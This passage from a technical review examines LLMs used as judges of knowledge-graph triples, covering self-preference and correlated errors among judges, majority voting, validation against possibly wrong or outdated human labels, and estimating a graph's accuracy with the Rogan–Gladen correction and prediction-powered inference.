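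Suppose that 85% of a set of generated triples are true, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 on triples from other sources. If the judge's errors are independent of the generator's, 96% of the triples that pass will be true. But if half of the false triples reflect errors that the judge shares, and it accepts all of these, its specificity falls to 0.40. It then removes 40% of the false triples instead of 80%, and 89% of the triples that pass are true.

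Researchers first described this bias as self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that models tend to overrate their own responses. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites later work that linked this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge. A long answer can be familiar because of its style, but a triple has almost no style, so its familiarity has to come mostly from its content.

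Krumdick and colleagues found that judges were, on average, more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, particularly when they had no reference answer or had written the reference themselves. Even a judge with no preference for its own text would accept more of its own errors, because those are all on questions it couldn't answer, while other models' errors include many on questions it could answer.

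A judge from the same family has a milder version of the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Being from the same company raised the rate by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. One pair of models from Google and the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

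The researchers then graded the other models using one model's answers as the key. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own family, and underrated stronger ones. In a made-up example, the judge is right on 80% of questions and the other model on 70%, all of which the judge also gets right. Both are therefore wrong on the 20% that the judge gets wrong. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge marks those answers correct, which adds 12 points to the other model's score and raises it to 82%.

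Self-judging can still be useful. In *Noise or Nuance* (2025), Clay, Jiménez-Ruiz and Madhyastha had the small model Qwen3 8B complete triples from memory, naming the missing object for 100 pairs of an entity and a relation, and then filter its own output. In the judging filter, the model scored each triple from 0 to 100 three times, and the triple passed if its average score was at least 50.

| Filter | Precision | Recall |
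|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Model judges each triple | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Model checks that the triple survives rewriting as a sentence | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Object must appear at least twice | 0.15 | 0.34 |

The judge removed many wrong objects and almost no right ones, so the model does not simply approve whatever it has written. But most of what it removed probably never reflected a belief. In a separate test, extracting the objects from the model's replies with fixed text rules alone raised precision to 0.27 without any filter, so much of what the judge removed may have been text fragments or answers of the wrong type, which a judge can spot without knowing the fact. On average, more than half of the objects that passed were still wrong, and the firmly held errors should be among them. The repetition filter's weak result also fits this explanation, since a model repeats a false belief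 as readily as a true one.

For errors of belief, the judge needs information that the generator didn't have, either from documents or from a different model.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Voting among several models is an obvious way to bring in that information. Suppose three judges are each right on 80% of triples and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

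0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three judges are each correct 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is correct nearly 90% of the time. If they make identical errors, the vote is correct 80% of the time, and paying for the two extra judges doesn't improve accuracy.

The majority can be more or less accurate than these figures. If no two judges ever err on the same triple, the majority is always right. But if exactly two judges err on every triple that any judge gets wrong, the majority is right on only 70% of triples.

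A vote also strengthens any leaning the judges share. Three independent judges with DeepSeek-V3's sensitivity of 0.52 and specificity of 0.82 on DBpedia would reach a specificity of 0.91 by majority vote. Their sensitivity would rise only to 0.53, because voting barely changes accuracy when each judge is right about half the time. If each judge instead had Llama 3.1's specificity of 0.43, a vote would lower specificity to 0.40.

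*DAFE* (2025) asks two judges first and calls a third only if they disagree, which gives the same result as a majority vote of three. Two independent judges that are each 80% accurate disagree on 32% of triples, so the method averages 2.32 calls per triple instead of three. Judges that share errors disagree less often, so the method makes fewer calls, but voting also corrects fewer errors.

### How independent real judges are

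Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far judges' errors coincide. Their judges choose the better of two responses, so the numbers may not carry over to triples. The main group has ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation ρ between the errors of two judges was 0.21, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

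effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For ten judges, it is about 3.5. This figure measures how much the votes reduce statistical uncertainty and doesn't predict the majority's accuracy.

The stronger models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on about 92% of 400 pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56, even though the models come from three different companies. Their majority vote was right on 93% of the pairs, compared with the 98% expected if their errors had been independent. On a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, the models averaged 71% and their majority vote scored 68%.

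Wrong human labels may explain part of the high correlation, because every judge that gets a mislabeled pair right counts as wrong. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently erred on another 4% of the pairs, the judges would score about 92%, and their errors would correlate at about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues tested this by flipping up to 10% of the labels, and the correlation hardly moved. But they report this for the ten small-model judges, which were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few wrong labels mattered much less. For triples, an outdated label such as Roku's old headquarters could likewise make several well-informed judges appear to share a mistake.

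*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between LLMs and a cheaper, faster kind of judge, with the LLMs repeating nearly all of that judge's confident errors. The study lists shared training, overly literal reading, unstated conventions and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes, but its data can't separate their effects.

Mixing strong and weak judges makes the votes more independent, but this doesn't help much if the weak judges are often wrong. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of a leading model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority was right on 91.5% of the pairs, slightly below the 93% for the three leading models from different companies.

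The researchers also tried voting rules that discount judges with similar errors. On samples from eight factuality datasets, none of these rules had higher precision than a plain majority.

### FactCheck's votes

Shami and colleagues had their four open models vote on every triple in FactCheck. A triple was judged true if it got three or four "true" votes and false if it got one or none. A two-two split went to a fifth model. They tried three tie-breakers: a larger version of the model that agreed with the majority most often, a larger version of the one that agreed least often, and GPT-4o mini.

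Without evidence, 14% to 26% of the triples ended in a tie, compared with 6% to 9% with evidence. With evidence, the choice of tie-breaker changed F1(T) by at most one point, which supports Shami and colleagues' conclusion that the choice hardly matters. But it mattered more without evidence when the prompt used the structured template and no examples, the setting that produced the most ties. There, F1(T) on FactBench was 0.74 with one tie-breaker and 0.63 with another.

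With the first tie-breaker, the vote had a higher F1(T) than the best of the four models in only one of the twelve combinations of test set and method, by one point. It had a higher F1(F) in six of the twelve, by one to four points.

Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, calculated from the F1 scores, gives a somewhat kinder picture:

| Method | FactBench: best single model | FactBench: vote | DBpedia: best single model | DBpedia: vote |
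|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Template | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Template and examples | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Evidence | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

On DBpedia, the vote separated true triples from false ones slightly better than any of the four models alone, whichever method they used. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could come from rounding in the published scores, and some of the gain may come from the tie-breaker, which was larger than the model it replaced. Voting with examples and no search did about as well on DBpedia as the best single model with evidence. Running the four models one after another takes about three seconds per triple, while collecting the evidence takes six minutes.

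The comparison is also a little unfair to voting, because no one knows which single model is best until they have scored them all. A user who picked Mistral with examples for its high F1(T) on DBpedia would have had an F1(F) of 0.20, compared with 0.40 for the vote. Voting seems to help here mainly by protecting against a bad choice of model.

### Do judges of triples make the same mistakes?

Two studies disagree about whether models make the same errors when judging triples. Shami and colleagues write that open models share much of their knowledge "as well as their error profiles", which they give as a reason voting gains so little. Marchesin and colleagues report "limited overlap" between the errors of their four models and conclude that the models complement each other, so they use the models' votes to guide which triples people check. The disagreement is odd because Marchesin and Silvello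 co-wrote both papers.

Part of it comes from how each study measures overlap. Shami and colleagues point out that the largest group of triples is generally the one that all four models judged correctly. This is poor evidence that the models share errors, because it would happen even if their errors were independent. Four independent judges, each 80% accurate, would all be right on 41% of triples, while any particular judge would be the only one wrong on just 10%.

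Their other figures are better evidence. If the models' errors were independent, the rate of ties would follow from each model's sensitivity and specificity:

| Test set and method | Ties expected with independent errors | Ties observed |
|---|---|---|
| FactBench, direct question | 24% | 16% |
| FactBench, evidence | 9% | 6% |
| DBpedia, direct question | 30% | 17% |
| DBpedia, evidence | 28% | 9% |

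Every row had fewer ties than expected, so the models tended to be right and wrong together. A common leaning towards "true" or "false" can't explain this, because the calculation already includes it.

The count of mistakes also suggests that the models tend to err on the same triples. On DBpedia with evidence, the four models made 11,651 mistakes in total. Shami and colleagues give a "unique ratio" of 0.41, which is consistent with their other results if it means the number of different triples divided by the number of mistakes. If so, the mistakes fell on about 4,800 triples, each misjudged by 2.4 models on average. Independent errors would have fallen on about 7,200 triples.

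Marchesin and colleagues put their overlap figures in an online repository, and the paper itself gives no number for "limited". The word can fit errors that are strongly related. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 20% of triples and both wrong on 12%. Of the triples that at least one of them gets wrong, only 43% are wrong for both, which one could fairly call limited overlap. But independent judges would both be wrong on only 4%, so these two err together three times as often as chance would predict. (The measure of Kim and colleagues doesn't help here. With only two possible verdicts, two judges that are both wrong always agree.)

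The data probably explain little. Both studies used the same 9,344 DBpedia triples, and that is where the FactCheck models shared their errors most.

The choice of models may explain more. FactCheck's four models all have 7 to 9 billion parameters, while the four used by Marchesin and colleagues range from 8 billion to 685 billion. Hossain and colleagues found a low correlation between leading and small models, which suggests that a group containing both would share fewer errors. But DeepSeek-V3 is the only very large model that Marchesin and colleagues used, and the other three are much closer in size to FactCheck's, so this applies only to the three of the six possible pairs that include DeepSeek-V3.

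The largest real difference between the two studies is probably evidence. Marchesin and colleagues gave their models no documents, whereas FactCheck's count of mistakes comes from runs in which all four models judged each triple from the same collected pages, so a misleading page can lead all four to the same mistake. On DBpedia, evidence cut ties from 17% to 9%. If the models' errors had been independent, ties would have fallen only from 30% to 28%. The models came to agree much more without becoming much more accurate, so a low rate of ties is a poor sign that the verdicts are right. Even without evidence, though, FactCheck's models tied less often than independent judges would, so the documents don't explain all of the shared errors.

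The two groups could largely settle the question with the DBpedia verdicts they already have. For each pair of models, they would count the triples that both got wrong and compare that count with the number expected if the models' errors were independent, separately for true and false triples. It would also be worth giving each model its own search results before a vote, so that one bad page couldn't mislead all of them.

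## How judges are tested against human labels

Researchers validate a judge by having people label a sample of triples and comparing these labels with the judge's verdicts. They have to compare the two triple by triple, because similar totals, like those in the evaluation of GPTKB 2.0, can hide disagreements about individual triples.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of triples that get the same label from the judge and from people. Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects it for chance:

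κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the raw agreement, and c is the agreement expected if the judge assigned the same numbers of "true" and "false" labels at random.

The correction matters most when nearly all triples are true. These are Mistral's verdicts on YAGO with evidence, worked out from the F1 scores and error counts that Shami and colleagues report:

| | Mistral answers "true" | Mistral answers "false" | Total |
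|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled true | 1,277 | 98 | 1,375 |
| Labelled false | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Total | 1,287 | 99 | 1,386 |

Mistral agreed with the human labels on 1,278 triples, or 92.2%, but it caught only one of the eleven errors. Rejecting 99 triples at random would also give an expected agreement of 92.2%, so κ is 0.00. A judge that always answers "true" would reach 99.2% agreement, again with a κ of zero.

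κ has a weakness of its own, because it depends on the share of true triples. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.60 has a κ of 0.40 if half the triples are true, 0.31 if 85% are, and 0.03 on YAGO. Values of κ from different test sets are therefore hard to compare, and it helps to see sensitivity and specificity next to them.

### BeQu and its judge

BeQu, the benchmark in *Beyond Questions*, measures LLMs' factual knowledge by prompting them to write everything they can about an entity as triples. For each of 10,000 entities, the researchers collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. To measure precision, a judge uses the ten most relevant passages to label a model's triple as entailed, contradicted or open. To measure recall, the judge decides whether the model's triples entail a triple extracted from the documents.

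The researchers compared seven candidate judges and chose Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open model. It agreed with people most often, 83% of the time, and had an average κ of 0.721 with the other six candidates.

The 83% comes from 200 triples, 100 for each direction. Its standard error is √(0.83 × 0.17 / 200), or 0.027, so the true rate probably lies between 78% and 88%. The figure may also be slightly too high, because the researchers picked Gemma for having the best score. If all seven candidates agreed with people 80% of the time and erred independently, the best of them would still score about 84% by chance in a sample of this size. Real judges share errors, which makes this effect smaller.

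The mix of labels matters here too. Over the 20 models in the main experiment, Gemma's verdicts were as follows:

| Direction | Entailed | Open | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 49.2% | 43.8% | 7.0% |
| Recall | 19.2% | 74.9% | 5.9% |

If the 200 triples had the same mix of labels, only about 13 were contradicted, which is very few for testing the label closest to "false". If the human labels also had that mix, 83% agreement would correspond to a κ of about 0.68, slightly below Gemma's average κ with the other judges.

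Both the people and the judge labelled entailment, so the 83% doesn't measure how often Gemma is right about the facts. The error analysis in *Beyond Questions* suggests that many true triples were labelled open.

One cause was that the passages didn't always state the fact explicitly, which the judge noted in its explanations for 15% of the open verdicts on precision. For (Derozio Memorial College, locatedIn, Rajarhat), the passages gave the college's location only as Kolkata, which includes Rajarhat. The document collection was also limited. In a test on 100 entities, 20 documents contained 55% of the information found in 50, according to an LLM that checked which facts were new.

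Another cause, according to the researchers, was that the judge sometimes required near-verbatim support. In 7% of the open verdicts on recall, its explanation was again that the fact wasn't explicit. One model had described Ramal de Braga as a railway line and listed its connections, operator and length, but the judge left (Ramal de Braga, type, branch line) open. The criticism of the judge seems a little harsh in this case, since not every railway line is a branch line.

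### Why agreement among judges doesn't establish accuracy

A κ of 0.721 among judges shows that they read the passages in similar ways, but they may also share mistakes. FactCheck has both kinds of agreement for the same runs, here on DBpedia with evidence:

| Model | Agrees with the models' majority vote | Agrees with the human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 | 95.3% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 96.1% | 72.5% |
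| Llama 3.1 | 84.8% | 62.4% |
| Mistral | 94.5% | 72.1% |

Each model's own vote counts towards the majority, which raises the agreement scores in the first column, and all four models read the same pages. Agreement is still somewhat informative, since Llama 3.1 differed most from the others and was also the least accurate. But using agreement alone to judge accuracy would greatly overestimate all four models.

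### What wrong labels do to a good judge

Human labels contain errors too, and these affect some scores more than others. Suppose that 850 of 1,000 triples are true and people mislabel 6% of the true triples and 6% of the false ones. They then label 51 true triples false and 9 false triples true. A judge that makes no mistakes would have a measured sensitivity of 799/808, or 0.99, but a measured specificity of only 141/192, or 0.73, because more than a quarter of the triples labelled false are actually true.

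Errors of this kind could explain part of the low specificity on DBpedia, but not why the judges in FactCheck rejected a quarter or more of its true triples even with evidence.

The quality of human labels also varies by annotator. In *Utility-Oriented Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation with Limited Annotations*, the source of the DBpedia labels, Marchesin, Silvello and Alonso (2024) found that LLMs could match low-quality human annotators. Agreement with such annotators would therefore be a poor test of a judge.

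### What relabelling studies found

The best figures on label errors come from tasks similar to judging triples, in which a person or model decides whether a text supports a statement. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had four LLMs relabel 160 examples from each of four datasets. When the LLMs' combined verdict differed from the original label, two experts decided the correct label without seeing either one.

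| Dataset | LLMs disagree with the label | Label wrong | Share of disagreements where the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact verification) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

On VitaminC, the dataset of the four closest to judging triples, nearly half of the LLMs' apparent errors were due to wrong labels. Correcting those labels raised the LLMs' accuracy from 82.5% to 90.6%. When the LLMs were more than 95% confident in a different label, the original label was wrong over two thirds of the time.

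This method can only raise the LLMs' scores, though, because the experts never looked at examples where the LLMs agreed with the label. Any mistake that both made still counts as a correct answer.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar filter to 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. People inspected the 344 examples in which an LLM disagreed with the label and three LLM judges approved of the first LLM's reasoning. They found that 117 had wrong labels (6.7% of all 1,749 examples), 159 were ambiguous (9.1%) and the first LLM was wrong in the other 68.

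The two annotators assigned to each case agreed only 52.4% of the time at first. These were the hardest cases, so the rate would be higher on ordinary ones. Some cases were ambiguous because the document left something out or a word had several meanings, and others because it was unclear how exactly a number had to match. Knowledge graph triples have the same problems, and often provide less context for resolving them.

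Correcting the labels and dropping the ambiguous cases changed the ranking of the models. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact verification, fell from second to fifth of nine, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. The method may have caused part of this shift, because LLMs flagged the labels for review and the annotators read the LLMs' reasoning before deciding. Seo and colleagues did not rank the four LLMs that had flagged the labels, but other LLMs may well make similar judgments.

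The study by Kolli and colleagues shows how much a relabelling result can depend on how many annotators must find the evidence sufficient. They report sufficient evidence for over 70% of the "not enough information" claims, counting every claim where at least one of the two annotators found it sufficient. The two gave the same answer for only 70.7% of the claims (Fleiss' κ = 0.385). Together these figures imply that both found the evidence sufficient for only about 46%. On those claims, a judge that correctly answered "true" or "false" would have lost points against the original label. For roughly another 29%, the annotators disagreed, so the outcome depends on whose answer is used.

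Labels copied from a graph without a human check can be much worse. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) manually audited more than 1,000 questions from 16 datasets for question answering over knowledge graphs. In the two most widely used, WebQSP and CWQ, only 52% and 49% of the sampled answers were correct. In *DRBENCHER* (2026), experts reviewed 354 questions that software had generated from a knowledge graph and found 76% valid. Excluding errors caused by wrong or outdated graph entries raised this to 84%.

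### Labels that have gone out of date

A label can also be correct when someone assigns it and wrong later. For example, a DBpedia triple might name a company's chief executive in 2015. A judge that searches the web today finds the successor, rejects the triple and is marked wrong under the snapshot convention. A judge that answers for 2015 can also be marked wrong for accepting the triple if the annotators looked up the current chief executive.

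Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how outdated five question sets released between 2017 and 2023 had become in *When Benchmarks Age*. They selected the questions whose answers can change and searched for the current answers. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the reference answers to these questions were out of date. One set still gave China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it. GPT-4o mini was penalised for an up-to-date answer on 17% to 24% of these questions, depending on the set. The figures are approximate, because the search pipeline's answers matched its evidence only about 90% of the time in a manual check.

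When a test set's labels are outdated, giving the judge an equally outdated document can raise its score while making its verdicts less correct. BoolQ, one of the sets, supplies a passage with each question. Without the passage, Qwen2.5-7B matched current facts more often than the old labels, by 2.7 percentage points, but with the passage it matched the old labels more often than current facts, by 12.2 points.

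How much this matters depends on the graph. In a sample of 100 BeQu entities, knowledge about 46, such as historical events, will never change. Knowledge about another 29 was unlikely to change, and knowledge about the remaining 25, mostly young public figures, was likely to change.

### False triples that turn out to be true

In many test sets, software made the false triples by swapping one entity for another. This is safe for birthplaces, since a person has only one, but replacing the object of (Marie Curie, award, Nobel Prize in Physics) with "Nobel Prize in Chemistry" produces another true triple, because Curie won both. Software can discard the new triple if the graph already contains it, but graphs are incomplete, so some true triples may stay in the test set labeled false. A judge that accepts one of these is marked wrong even though it is correct.

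More plausible substitutes are more likely to be true. *HaSa* (2023) compared random substitutes with ones that a model scored as likely, and checked both against facts held back from two graphs. The likely substitutes included far more true ones. Heo and colleagues' English test set may have this problem, since they deliberately chose similar substitutes.

Checking the substitutes by hand largely solves the problem. In *CoDEx* (Safavi and Koutra, 2020), models proposed objects of the right type to form plausible triples that were missing from the graph, and the researchers labelled each triple true or false. For example, they labelled (Frédéric Chopin, occupation, conductor) false.

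Two independent annotators relabelled 100 of the candidate triples and agreed with the researchers 89.5% of the time on average. In 81% of the disagreements, the researchers had chosen "true" and the annotator "false". The reverse therefore occurred in only about 2% of the sample.

A test set's definition of "false" can cause the same problem. In *Validating ChatGPT Facts through RDF Knowledge Graphs and Sentence Similarity* (2023), the researchers labelled 2,000 facts written by ChatGPT and counted a fact as erroneous if they found no evidence for it online. A judge would therefore be marked wrong for accepting a true fact that was too obscure for them to find.

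### What a sound validation needs

The sample should contain errors that arose naturally in the graph, since judges score higher on artificial ones. It also needs enough of them. To measure a specificity of about 0.70 to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes

1.96² × 0.70 × 0.30 / 0.05² ≈ 323 false triples.

In a graph that is 85% accurate, people would have to label about 2,150 random triples to find about 320 incorrect ones, which would take 42 hours at 70 seconds per triple. In a graph that is 99% accurate, they would have to label about 32,300 triples, which would take 628 hours. Sampling more heavily from triples that several models reject would reduce the work, but the calculation would have to correct for the uneven sampling.

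DBpedia is the only natural test set with enough false triples by this standard. NELL has 161 false triples, which gives a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points, and YAGO has 11 false triples.

The triples should also use the predicates of the graph that the judge will work on. A good score on NELL's sports facts is weak evidence that a judge will do well on a medical graph like UMLS, where the main difficulty was the meaning of the relations. Even DBpedia's 9,344 triples average fewer than nine per predicate, too few to show which predicates a judge handles badly. A company with its own graph could start with the predicates it relies on most and give the annotators the same definitions as the judge.

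Each label needs a date and a source, and the judge should be given the date to answer for. At least two people should label each triple without seeing the judge's verdict, and they should be able to mark it as impossible to decide. If they later recheck triples where they disagreed with the judge, they should also recheck some where they agreed with it. Anyone choosing between several judges should score the winner again on a second sample, because luck may have raised its score on the first.

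## Estimating the accuracy of a whole graph from a judge's verdicts

The share of triples that a judge labels true looks like an estimate of the graph's accuracy, μ. But it leaves out the true triples that the judge rejects and includes the false ones that it accepts:

share labelled true = μ × sensitivity + (1 − μ) × (1 − specificity)

On DBpedia, where μ is 0.85, DeepSeek-V3 had a sensitivity of 0.52 and a specificity of 0.82 without documents. It therefore labels this share of the triples true:

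0.85 × 0.52 + 0.15 × 0.18 = 0.47

Anyone who took this figure at face value would conclude that more than half of DBpedia's triples were wrong, when only 15% are.

The share of triples that DeepSeek-V3 labels true would also change little if the graph improved. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would label 52% of the triples true in a perfect graph and 18% in a graph with no true triples. If editors raised DBpedia's accuracy from 85% to 95%, that share would rise only from 47% to 50%.

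### When the errors cancel out

Marchesin and colleagues calculated this share for four models on three test sets:

| Judge | NELL (μ = 0.91) | DBpedia (μ = 0.85) | FactBench (μ = 0.28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Command R | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.18 |

The accuracy estimated from Llama 3.1's verdicts on NELL is off by only three points because most of the model's errors cancel out. It wrongly rejected about 150 true triples and wrongly accepted about 90 of the 161 false ones. Anyone who used the individual verdicts to clean up the graph would delete the true triples it rejected and keep more than half of the false ones.

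The two kinds of error cancel exactly when

μ = (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge overestimates a graph's accuracy when the true accuracy is below a certain point and underestimates it above that point. At the point itself, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out, so the estimate is correct. For Llama 3.1 on NELL, the point is 0.86, close to the graph's true accuracy of 0.91. For DeepSeek-V3 on DBpedia, it is 0.27, so a judge with the same error rates would estimate accuracy correctly on a graph where only 27% of the triples were true. Most well-known graphs are probably above this point, because they contain many true triples that a judge can wrongly reject and few false ones that it can wrongly accept. All eight estimates for NELL and DBpedia are too low.

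An accurate estimate for the whole graph is therefore weak evidence that a judge can assess individual triples. DBpedia's accuracy is 85%, so a program that ignored the triples and answered "true" at random 85% of the time would estimate it correctly on average.

### Working backwards from the share

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, the formula can be solved for μ:

μ = (share labelled true + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

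For DeepSeek-V3 on DBpedia, this gives (0.469 + 0.82 − 1) / 0.34 = 0.85, the correct value. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 and long used in medicine to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction is guaranteed to recover the true μ here, because the sensitivity and specificity come from the same 9,344 human labels as μ. With all those labels, the judge would be unnecessary. In practice, people label a sample, compare their labels with the judge's verdicts to estimate the two rates, and apply the correction to the rest of the graph.

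Borrowing the rates from another graph would save this work, but the results can be very wrong. These are the estimates for DBpedia with DeepSeek-V3's rates from each test set:

| Source of the rates | Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated accuracy of DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| FactBench | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| NELL | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

With NELL's rates, the "corrected" estimate is much worse than the uncorrected 0.47.

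Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem when using one set of rates to compare two models' answers to biology questions. The judge was much better at telling right from wrong answers for one model than for the other, so the comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. The same could happen with two versions of a graph if the newer one contains subtler errors.

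*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction under better conditions. Its judge decided whether items from different reviewers were similar, with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. However, the sample used to estimate these rates contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human. The paper assumes that the rates also apply to such pairs, which it calls plausible but untested.

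### Why the correction can be worse than no judge

The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, known as Youden's J, so a small J magnifies any error in the observed share of facts the judge marks true. On DBpedia, Llama 3.1 has a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.43, which gives a J of 0.18. Dividing by 0.18 multiplies an error by about 5.6, so if the observed share is off by two points, the estimated accuracy is off by about eleven points.

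The observed share is usually the most precise number in the formula, since the judge can label the whole graph. Errors in the other two numbers have these effects:

- An error in sensitivity is multiplied by μ/J, which is 4.7 for Llama 3.1 on DBpedia.
- An error in specificity is multiplied by (1 − μ)/J, which is 0.8.

Sensitivity matters more than specificity here because most of the triples are true. It is also easier to estimate from a random sample, which contains many true triples and few false ones.

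But a useful estimate still takes many labels. Suppose people label 200 random DBpedia triples, of which 170 are true and 30 are false. These labels alone let them estimate the graph's accuracy to within about 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If they use the labels to correct a judge's verdicts instead, the margin grows to about 20 points with DeepSeek-V3 and about 34 points with Llama 3.1, so they would get a more precise estimate without either judge.

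Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when the correction beats a plain average of the same number of human labels. If a graph is 85% accurate and the judge recognises true and false triples equally well, the judge needs a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.91. None of the judges tested on DBpedia came close to this threshold, even with evidence. The researchers' own tests used people's preferences between chatbot answers. None of seven judges met the condition for beating the plain average on one benchmark, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another.

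A judge that labels every triple true has a J of zero, so the formula can't produce an estimate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a judge monitoring AI agents caught only about a fifth of the known types of failure. If such a judge reports almost no failures, we can infer nothing about the true rate without human labels. Likewise, a judge that finds no false triples in a graph may have missed them.

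The formula can also give an accuracy below 0% or above 100%. For example, if Llama 3.1 labelled 80% of a graph true, its DBpedia rates would give an accuracy of 128%. An impossible result is a sign that the rates don't fit the graph or that the sample was too small.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many machine verdicts with a few human labels without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The judge labels the whole graph, people label a random sample, and the estimate is

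judge's share for the graph + (human share for the sample − judge's share for the sample)

Suppose DeepSeek-V3 labels 47% of DBpedia true. People check 200 random triples and find that 86% are true, while DeepSeek-V3 labels 49% of the same 200 true. The estimate is 0.47 + (0.86 − 0.49) = 0.84. DeepSeek-V3 labelled a slightly larger share of the sample true than of the whole graph, which suggests that the sample contains a slightly larger share of true triples than the graph does. PPI therefore lowers the human estimate from 86% to 84%.

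With a judge this weak, however, a two-point difference is mostly noise. On DBpedia, basic PPI with DeepSeek-V3 would have a margin of about 7.5 points with 200 labels, compared with 5 points without the judge. A later version, PPI++, therefore gives the adjustment a weight λ:

human share for the sample + λ × (judge's share for the graph − judge's share for the sample)

If λ is 0, the judge has no influence, and if λ is 1, the result is basic PPI. The best λ for DeepSeek-V3 on DBpedia is about 0.17, so the estimate in the example would be 0.86 − 0.17 × 0.02, or just under 0.86.

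*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) studies how much human work this saves in machine translation. With the best λ and a large number of machine scores, the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the human and machine scores. The judge can't make the estimate less precise, because a useless judge gets a weight of zero. In practice, this guarantee is only approximate, because λ has to be estimated from the sample. Even a judge that is wrong more often than right can save some work, since λ can be negative.

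Applied to DeepSeek-V3's verdicts on triples, the rule gives these savings:

| Test set | Human labels saved |
|---|---|
| FactBench | 44% |
| NELL | 10% |
| DBpedia | 6% |

The saving is large only on FactBench, where the errors are artificial.

There is a simpler way to see why the saving on DBpedia is so small. Split the triples into those that DeepSeek-V3 accepts and those that it rejects. People measure the accuracy of each group from their sample, and the two results are averaged according to the size of the groups:

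0.47 × 0.94 + 0.53 × 0.77 = 0.85

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for true-or-false verdicts, this calculation is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples. The judge helps only if the triples it accepts and those it rejects differ a lot in accuracy. Here, even among the rejected triples, 77% are true.

Chen, Lu and colleagues also proved that basic PPI is always at least as precise as the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. They tested the methods on people's preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human labels for 10% of the data. The 90% intervals had these average widths:

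| Method | Width of the interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |
| Basic PPI | 0.35–0.44 |
| PPI++ | 0.27–0.30 |

An interval 0.76 wide covers most of the range from 0 to 1, so it is nearly useless. But PPI++ is less impressive than the comparison suggests. By the usual formula, the 40 to 50 human labels in each test would alone give an interval about 0.25 wide, so the judges' verdicts seem to have narrowed it little or not at all.

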